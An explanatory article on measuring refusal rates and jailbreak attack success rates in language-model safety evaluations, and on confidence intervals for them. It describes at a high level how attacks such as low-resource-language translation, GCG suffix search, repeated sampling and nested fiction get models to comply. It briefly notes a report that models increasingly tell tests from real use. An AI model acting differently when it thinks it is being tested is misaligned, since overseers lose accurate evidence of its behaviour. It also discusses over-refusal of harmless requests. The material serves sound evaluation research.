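# Statistical significance and attack coverage in safety evaluations of language models

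## Safety test sets, refusal rates and attack success rates

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds to requests it should decline, such as requests for help with fraud or making a weapon. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models or to test whether a new defence works. The result is usually either the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused or the percentage it complied with.

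That percentage depends on choices made at several steps. The evaluator first chooses a set of harmful requests, where a request means the underlying thing someone asks for, however they word it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a public test set at 100 to 500 requests. Researchers short of computing power often run only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 requests.

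The evaluator can send these requests as written or apply an attack first. An attack, commonly called a jailbreak, rewords, encodes or frames a request so that the model may comply when it would otherwise decline. An attack variant is one specific way of doing this, and an attack family is a group of variants that use the same idea, such as role-play or gradual escalation over a conversation.

A model's responses depend partly on chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally samples one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many researchers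 evaluate this way because it is convenient and nearly repeatable, but public chatbots mostly use random sampling, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can look robust under greedy decoding and still produce harmful text fairly often under realistic sampling. Computer hardware also adds a little variation. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how safety changes when operators save computing by running fewer of a model's internal "expert" sub-networks, includes four reruns of each original model with the prompts in a different order. The overall rate moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points with nothing else changed.

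The last element is the judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether each response counts as compliance. In *SafeStart*, a classifier called Llama Guard 3 labels the responses to 472 requests as safe or harmful. Because judges make mistakes, a second classifier and two human annotators check it. The evaluator then averages the verdicts to get a rate.

That rate describes a model in a particular configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them. On Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The same weights therefore failed about eleven times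 as often in the first setting as in the second. Smaller details also affect results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one Llama model under several reasonable setups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, it was 47%.

### Three rates

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which the judge marks the model as having complied. For $n$ requests,

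$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeded on request $i$ and 0 if it failed. People also quote an ASR for plain requests with no attack applied.

Some attacks get several tries at each request. The request then usually counts as a success if any try works, and the rate is written ASR@N, where N is the number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this is a fraction of requests, not of responses. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, so an ASR is almost uninterpretable without the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect with 50 plainly worded requests to an older Llama model. Their judge, a language model, counted no successes in the baseline run. When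 they collected 100 responses to each request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those responses were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may well be lower.

Refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, for example when it wanders off the subject or talks around the request without giving anything useful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), a drug-research agent called DrugAgent had an ASR of only 1.3% but explicitly refused just 8.7% of the harmful requests. The refusal figure comes from a search for stock refusal phrases, which may have missed some politely worded refusals, but these are very unlikely to account for all of the remaining 90%. A response can also refuse part of a request and still be graded a failure. In one response Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 declined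 to name an injection dose and then went into detail on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many responses of this type as failures, though a search for refusal phrases could easily have passed them.

More basically, neither rate measures whether a model is useful. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has a refusal rate of 100% and an ASR of 0% on any test set and against any attack. Evaluators therefore also send harmless requests and report over-refusal, the share of these that the model declines. Test sets for over-refusal favour harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, one of the best known, includes a question about how to stab a balloon. Definitions of over-refusal also differ somewhat. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), for example, counts partial refusals of safe prompts along with full ones.

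Over-refusal can separate systems that look alike on ASR. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that did equally well on a standard set of harmful requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts, one defended model refused nearly everything, while the other stayed close to the undefended model. (The prompts came from a set chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, so neither result says much about everyday use.) Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 models that anyone can download. Some of their results on a test set called OR-Bench, rounded to one decimal place:

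| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the familiar trade-off between caution and helpfulness, but Qwen and Airavata don't. Qwen did well on both counts, while Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to more than one in ten harmful ones. The right-hand column is less reliable than the left, because the verdicts on unsafe responses depended a good deal on which of two judges Al Hasan and Biswas used.

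### How far to trust a rate

Suppose a developer sends each of 400 harmful requests once, in plain wording, to an old version of a model and to a new one. The judge finds that the old version complied with 40 and the new version with 28. The ASR at one attempt fell from 10% to 7%, and if every other response was a refusal, the refusal rate rose from 90% to 93%. The developer wants to announce that the new version is safer.

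One reason for doubt is that the developer tried only 400 requests. These are a sample from the much larger set of requests that users might send, which statisticians call the population. With a different sample of 400, the old version might have complied with 35 requests, or with 47. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one such sample to another. A larger sample reduces it, but halving it takes four times as many requests.

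A confidence interval expresses sampling uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The measured rate is 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The "95%" means that if evaluators drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true rate. The evaluator can't tell whether a particular interval is one of them.

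To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator can run a significance test. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as big as the one in the data if the versions do not really differ (the null hypothesis). By convention, many researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Developers make similar judgements informally when they compare releases. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but within the margin of error.

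People often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or wrongly take a large one to show that there is no difference. In their 21-model study, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, with a p-value of 0.89, and concluded that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 21 models the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which leaves room for a moderate relationship in either direction. Their table does show that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety, but a single counterexample such as Airavata is enough to show that. In very large samples, the opposite mistake is easy to make, because a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

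The other doubt is whether the test includes the kinds of requests a determined user might send. The developer sent only plain requests. The new version might comply readily when someone translates a request into a language that its safety training barely covered, and testing it on 400 plain requests would not detect this. Using 40,000 plain requests would cut the standard error to a tenth, but would still provide no information about translated ones.

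Beyer and colleagues note that real prompts need not resemble the benchmark's, so the uncertainty about behaviour in the world is probably much larger than their calculated interval of about 8 points either side. They suspect that some rather naive attacks, such as translation, work partly because public test sets are so repetitive, consisting mostly of short, direct requests in English. Testing more attacks may not close a further gap between test and use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

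Both doubts involve something called coverage, but the word has a different meaning in each. Interval coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval method produces an interval containing the true value. A 95% method that works correctly has interval coverage of 95%. Attack coverage is how much of the space of possible attacks a test suite represents. An interval method can have the correct interval coverage even when the suite contains only one attack.

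Suppose the developer responds to the second doubt by writing 20 attack variants of each request, which makes 8,000 prompts for each version of the model. The developer still has to ask how far the original 10% could be from the rate in the population, whether the drop from 40 to 28 flagged responses could be luck, and whether it helps that both versions faced the same requests. The 8,000 results come in groups of 20 that all ask for the same thing, so they may not carry twenty times as much information as 400. The judge may also flag some harmless responses, in which case some of the 28 were not real failures. The developer also has to decide whether to count a request as a failure when one of its 20 variants gets through or to average over the variants. Finally, the next attack someone tries may be unlike any of the 20.

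## Stating what the rate is meant to estimate

The developer's old model complied with 40 of 400 plain requests. That 10% could be an estimate of how often it complies with these particular requests, how often it complies with the harmful requests that real users send, or how often someone who keeps asking eventually gets help. The true values of these three quantities might be 10%, 2% and 60%. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

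A confidence interval around the 10% has no meaning until the developer picks an estimand. Before then, there is no true value for the interval to capture, and it isn't clear whether a repeated sample would consist of new responses to the same 400 requests or of 400 new requests.

### What defines an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken ASRs to survival rates in drug trials. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid however many patients took part, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies commonly make this kind of comparison. In their framework, an evaluator defines an ASR by specifying a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, and a rule for combining attempts.

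The success criterion defines what counts as a harmful response. Judges usually make some errors in applying it, but two judges may also disagree because they apply different definitions. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

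The population is the distribution of harmful requests, including how common each kind of request is. It matters whenever someone compares topics. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, the adult-content requests may just have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two topics would make sense if both sets of requests came from real user traffic, because the difference would then reflect how the model behaves in use.

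The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, and how the model is run. They include whether the attacker can see the model's weights, whether the attack was built against this model or a different one, and which system prompt and temperature the model uses.

### One attempt or the best of many

The rule for combining attempts can change an ASR more than the choice of attack does. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GCG searches automatically for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings.

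Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures estimate different things. For Generation Exploitation, the model gave eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. For GCG, the judge saw a single response after a 500-step search. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using prompts from different steps of its search.

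The success probability varies from one request to another. If $p$ is the probability for a request drawn from the population, and tries are independent, then the estimands for one attempt and for the best of $K$ are

$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \alpha_K = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^K\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. Knowing $\alpha_1$ does not tell the evaluator $\alpha_K$. Imagine 100 requests of which 20 always succeed and 80 never do. The ASR is 20% for one attempt and still 20% for the best of 49. Now imagine that 15 always succeed and the other 85 each succeed 6% of the time. The one-attempt ASR is again 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is about 96%.

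Chouldechova and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also lifted others from practically zero to a small probability, which 49 tries then magnified. (On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate rose more noticeably too.)

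Chouldechova and colleagues then used 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The best method in that comparison had a success rate of 0.88 on Llama 2 7B with about 50 tries per request, while the plain requests scored 0.31 with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 0.6 on this model. Much of the best method's apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the extra tries.

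Some of the 0.83 could be judge error, since 50 responses give a judge 50 chances to count a failed one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran their own test with 100 responses per plain request at the ordinary temperature of 0.8. Their judge put the ASR at 50%, and an informal check by hand put it at about 42%, so the effect of repetition was mostly real in that test. They recommend testing unmodified requests with as many tries as the attack gets.

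Changing the number of responses allowed per request can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In tests on the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one response per request for DeepInception, an attack based on nested fiction, and up to 25 for an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. The rewording attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they capped both at five responses, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The cap also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

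Attacks that use several variants raise a similar problem. Suppose two prompt templates each work on 30% of requests and never on the same ones. At least one template works on 60% of requests, but each template alone works on only 30%. Researchers have reported both kinds of rate as "Top-1 ASR". If they choose the best template using the same requests on which they report its score, that score will also tend to be too high, because chance partly determines which template scores highest.

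The right number of attempts depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. One attempt is appropriate for a user who asks once and gives up, and a large number for a determined attacker with cheap access. Beyer and colleagues note, however, that a provider could more easily spot and block a long run of near-identical prompts. A provider cannot block someone running a downloaded model this way.

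### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

A test set can also misrepresent its target population by including items that don't belong to that population. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate large AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with at least 80% of the plain requests in some categories, including adult content, but one of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering many of the 160 requests would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

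They checked one category, political activities, against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force then. Complying would clearly break the policy for one of the ten requests and clearly would not for two; the other seven were borderline. Several are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign scripts, and a model that answers "yes" has not written any. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Ten requests classified by critics of the original study can't establish how much of the full set is faulty, but they are enough to undermine its conclusion about political activities.

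Developers also disagree about what is harmful. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a widely used set of requests, includes drug questions about conduct that is legal in some places. They recommend comparing companies only on requests that most or all developers would want refused. A developer testing its own model can use its own policy, as long as someone checks each request against it.

### The fixed test set and the wider population

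Even with a sound set of requests, the evaluator has to choose between describing that set and generalising from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to an ASR.

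For the fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses. For the wider population, the evaluator must also allow for the fact that a different set of requests might have been easier or harder. Suppose there are $n$ independently drawn requests with $k$ responses to each, and the evaluator averages over all the responses. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model complies with request $i$, the squared standard errors are

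$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{W}{nk}, \qquad \text{SE}^2_{\text{wider}} = \frac{W}{nk} + \frac{B}{n},$$

where $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the randomness within each request, and $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ from one request to another.

To see the difference, suppose that the old version has a 50% chance of complying with each of 80 requests and no chance with the other 320. Its expected rate is 10%, with $W = 0.05$ and $B = 0.04$. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

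| Responses per request | For these 400 requests | For the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 |

Repeating the same 400 requests can eventually remove all uncertainty about the rate on those requests, but the standard error for the wider population never falls below 1 point unless the developer adds more requests.

Many evaluators use a simple formula that divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed benchmark and not on the wider population. The evidence comes from 22 models on three tests of ability, such as science questions, but the reasoning applies equally to refusals.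 (Keller and colleagues also fit mixed models, which narrow the wider interval at the price of more assumptions.)

How much a model's responses to the same request vary depends on the temperature. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a verdict based on one response agreed with the verdict from several responses 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. A single run at realistic settings can therefore misclassify a fair number of requests even when the judge makes no mistakes.

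Evaluators sometimes treat the fixed set as the population and run only part of it. If the developer picked 200 of the 400 requests at random, the standard error for the full set would be about 29% smaller than the usual formula gives, ignoring randomness in the responses, because half the population would already be in the sample. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) takes this approach and uses past results to choose which questions to ask. Its method matches the interval width of random selection with as few as a fifth of the queries. The intervals are for the score on the full benchmark and don't extend to questions outside it.

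The fixed set is the natural choice for checking whether an update broke something that used to work. But the developer in the example wants to announce that the new version is safer, and that claim covers requests beyond the 400.

### Settings are part of the estimand

Beyer and colleagues got their 71% to 85% range by running GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 requests each time. They counted a request as a success if any prompt along the search worked. The ASR was 77% with the chat template that Meta recommends (the template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends) and 85% with the default template from a popular software library. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision gave 71%, and changing the filter on which characters the attack may use gave 73% or 78%. GCG's search is partly random, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the range is 14 points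 wide.

For 77 successes in 100 requests, a standard 95% interval would extend about 8 points either side, without accounting for variation between evaluation settings. With 10,000 requests, the interval would shrink to less than a point either side, but the choice of template could still move the result by 8 points. The evaluator has to specify the settings as part of the estimand, or run several plausible setups and report the range.

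Some differences in success rates are mistakes, though. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues left it out of the text that GCG was trying to produce, the attack's success rate after 250 steps was 63%, compared with 91% when they included it. The 63% doesn't estimate anything an evaluator would want to know. Shared software such as *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which includes 12 attacks and has a companion package of 13 judges, should make such errors less common, but evaluators still have to choose the settings that match a particular deployment.

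### Hand-picked requests

A more basic objection to generalising is that the formulas for the wider population require a random sample, but people usually write or choose harmful requests by hand. On this view, a hand-picked suite is not a random sample of any population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, covering abilities as well as safety. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively.

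Berk and Freedman (2001) raise this objection against criminologists in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*. A researcher with data on the women in one shelter can treat them as the whole population and only describe them. The researcher can also treat them as a random sample from all the shelters in the area, which is unrealistic because shelters differ in whom they admit. A third option is to imagine a population of all the women whom similar social forces might have brought to the shelter. Berk and Freedman reply that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

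They also show that the independence assumption matters by simulating a probation officer who becomes more likely to cite someone after citing the previous person. For 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gave a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct value was 5.8. Someone who writes 400 harmful requests in a row, each suggested by the last, may well create the same kind of dependence.

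The objection is right about most published suites, but an interval is still justified in some cases. The software chooses tokens at random, so an interval for the fixed 400 requests doesn't require an imaginary population. An evaluator can also create a real wider population by collecting several thousand requests and drawing 400 of them at random. The interval then applies to the whole collection. If a language model writes each request independently under fixed instructions, the population is the requests it would write under those instructions, which may or may not resemble what attackers write.

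Reweighting can also sometimes help. Suppose half of the 400 requests concern hacking and half concern fraud, and the old version complied with 30 of the hacking requests (15%) and 10 of the fraud requests (5%). If the developer's logs show that real harmful requests are 20% hacking and 80% fraud, the weighted estimate is $0.2 \times 15\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 7\%$. This works only if the requests within each category resemble the real ones. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues warn in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (2020) that no correction is possible when whole groups are missing. For example, if the suite contains no translated requests, the developer has no results on them to reweight.

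When none of this is possible, Hirschauer and colleagues would drop p-values and intervals and just describe the data. That seems slightly too strict, because the developer can still ask how much the rate would vary *if* the 400 requests were independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones. If the fall from 10% to 7% is within that range, the developer has little basis for claiming a general improvement. If it is outside, the claim has passed one test, but the developer still can't read the interval as a range for the rate among real users or against attacks that nobody included.

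### What to write down before the run

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, puts defining the objectives ahead of running the evaluation and analysing the results. Writing the definition down first also prevents the evaluator from trying several judges or numbers of attempts and keeping the most flattering result. For the comparison of the two versions, the record might look like this:

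| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version complies less often than the old one with plainly worded harmful requests |
| Population | Requests similar to the 400 in the test; no claim about the mix that users send |
| Requests | The full list, how the developer chose it, who checked it against the usage policy, and which topics and languages it omits |
| Success criterion | The response gives specific help that the policy forbids, even if it also refuses part of the request |
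| Attacker | An ordinary user who sends one message and has no access to the weights |
| Attempts | One response per request, with no retries |
| Model settings | Exact versions, system prompt, chat template, temperature, numerical precision and maximum response length |
| Judge | Its version, instructions and threshold, the same for both models |

If the developer later adds attacks, the record should also include the maximum number of responses per request, the number of separate searches, the stopping rule and any other models that help write the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues advise against using the same model to guide an attack and to judge its results. If the evaluator can't avoid this, as in two of their own eight attacks, the evaluator should disclose it.

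## Computing a confidence interval for one rate

The new version complied with 28 of the 400 requests. Each compliance counts as a failure, so the failure rate in this sample is 7%. The developer wants a range for the failure rate in the wider population of similar requests.

The four common ways to compute a confidence interval all assume that the 400 outcomes are independent, that each request gets one response, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Repeats of the same request therefore can't count as extra requests. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and used 5,000 as its sample size, which very likely made its intervals too narrow.

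### Four formulas

Write $x$ for the number of failures, $n$ for the number of requests and $\hat p = x/n$ for the measured rate. The interval in most textbooks is the normal approximation, or Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\%}.$$

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. A value from a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre 95% of the time. If the true rate is $p$, the standard deviation of the measured rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, so the Wald formula substitutes $\hat p$, which gives an estimate called the standard error. For 28 failures in 400, the standard error is 1.28 percentage points and the 95% interval is 4.5% to 9.5%.

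The substitution makes the interval unreliable when failures are rare, as they often are in good safety results. A sample that happens to contain too few failures makes the estimate too low and the standard error too small, so the interval is centered too low and too narrow to compensate. With no failures, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the developer tried 400 requests or four. With one to three failures in 400, the lower limit is negative.

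The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but avoids the substitution. It includes every candidate rate $p$ for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 of *that candidate's* standard deviations:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

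For 28 failures in 400 requests, the 95% Wilson interval is 4.9% to 9.9%. Its centre is 7.4% rather than the observed 7%, roughly the rate the developer would get by adding two failures and two refusals to the data. With no failures, the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 0.95% for 400 requests.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which 28 or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which 28 or more would:

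$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, because it is simple to update. After $x$ failures in $n$ requests it becomes $\text{Beta}(a+x,\, b+n-x)$, so $a$ and $b$ act like counts of earlier failures and refusals. The uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, treats all rates as equally plausible, and the Jeffreys prior, $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

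| Method | 28 of 400 | Upper limit for 0 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 4.5% to 9.5% | 0% |
| Wilson | 4.9% to 9.9% | 0.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.7% to 10.0% | 0.92% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 4.9% to 9.9% | 0.92% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 4.8% to 9.8% | 0.63% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is easy to confuse with the interval from a uniform prior. For 75 successes in 150 trials, Beyer and colleagues report an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% and attribute it to a uniform prior, but it is the Clopper-Pearson interval. A uniform prior gives 42.1% to 57.9%.

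### How often each interval contains the true rate

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate.

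With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior interval were close to their nominal coverage at every dataset size.

The design favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small datasets, though this mostly went away with more data. A bigger limitation for safety work is that only about one in a hundred of the original true rates was below 1%. The Wald interval does much worse there than 92.5%. For a true rate of exactly 1%, the binomial distribution gives these coverages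 for nominal 95% intervals:

| Requests | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 400 | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 96% | 98% |

Coverage is only 63% mainly because 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures, and the Wald interval for those samples is 0% to 0%.

More data doesn't always improve the Wald interval's coverage, either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that at a true rate of 0.5% the coverage is 94.5% with 591 items and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which are about 15% of the total. Their upper limit falls from 0.5006% with 591 items to 0.4997% with 592, so the interval no longer includes the true rate. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of failures and non-failures are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues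 show that coverage can still drop to 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, nonetheless recommends the normal approximation for evaluations of language models. The central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance if there are enough questions, so one method handles both pass/fail results and fractional scores, and extends easily to groups of related questions and to comparisons between models. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary in ordinary cases. He also suggests that new test sets have at least 1,000 questions, but that number comes from a calculation about detecting a 3-point difference between two models, not from a test of whether the intervals are accurate.

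The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, though they deliberately name no cut-off. The expected number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation is accurate than the number of questions. Miller's method works well for a 1,000-question maths test on which a model scores 65%. It also works for 400 harmful requests if the true failure rate is 10%, where the Wald interval's coverage is about 95%. The expected number of failures in that test is 40. To expect as many, a test would need 4,000 requests at a true rate of 1%, and 40,000 at 0.1%.

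The Wilson interval is the better default for a single pass/fail rate because the evaluator doesn't know the true rate and software computes either interval instantly. The normal approximation is still useful for averages of fractional scores and for large, structured analyses. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero.

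Wilson intervals also have a weakness at very low rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes their coverage as near-nominal even for three runs and extreme rates, but this is true only on average. Brown and colleagues found that when the true rate is about $0.18/n$, coverage is 83.8% however large the sample. At that rate, about 16% of samples contain at least one failure, and a single failure is enough to push the lower limit above the true rate. This error is fairly harmless in a safety evaluation because the interval makes the model look worse than it is.

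### The dispute over Clopper-Pearson

The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. No ordinary method can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate, because the number of failures must be a whole number, and Clopper-Pearson always errs by making the interval too wide. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". They prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer a simplified version of Wilson that adds about two failures and two non-failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

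Several statisticians objected in replies printed with the paper. George Casella argued that a 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta complained that Brown and colleagues treat too much coverage as just as bad as too little, when most users would much rather have too much. They also pointed out that newer exact methods still guarantee the stated coverage but give shorter intervals than older exact methods. In their comparison, which used samples of 25, these intervals were even shorter than Wilson intervals when the true rate was below 10%.

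The two sides are judging the intervals by different standards. Wilson coverage is close to 95% when averaged over many possible true rates, while Clopper-Pearson coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. In a table with dozens of scores, the average matters more, so Wilson is the natural choice. A developer who has promised to release a model only if its failure rate is below some limit has more reason to use Clopper-Pearson, because that model has one true rate and Wilson coverage may be below 95% at that rate. In a test of moderate size, the guarantee also adds little width. For 28 of 400, the Clopper-Pearson interval is only about 0.2 points wider than the Wilson interval.

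### No failures at all

Now suppose that a later version complies with none of the 400 requests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the developer can work out how far above. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ increases, this chance falls, and at some point the result becomes too unlikely to be believable. Setting the chance to 5% and solving gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

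$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

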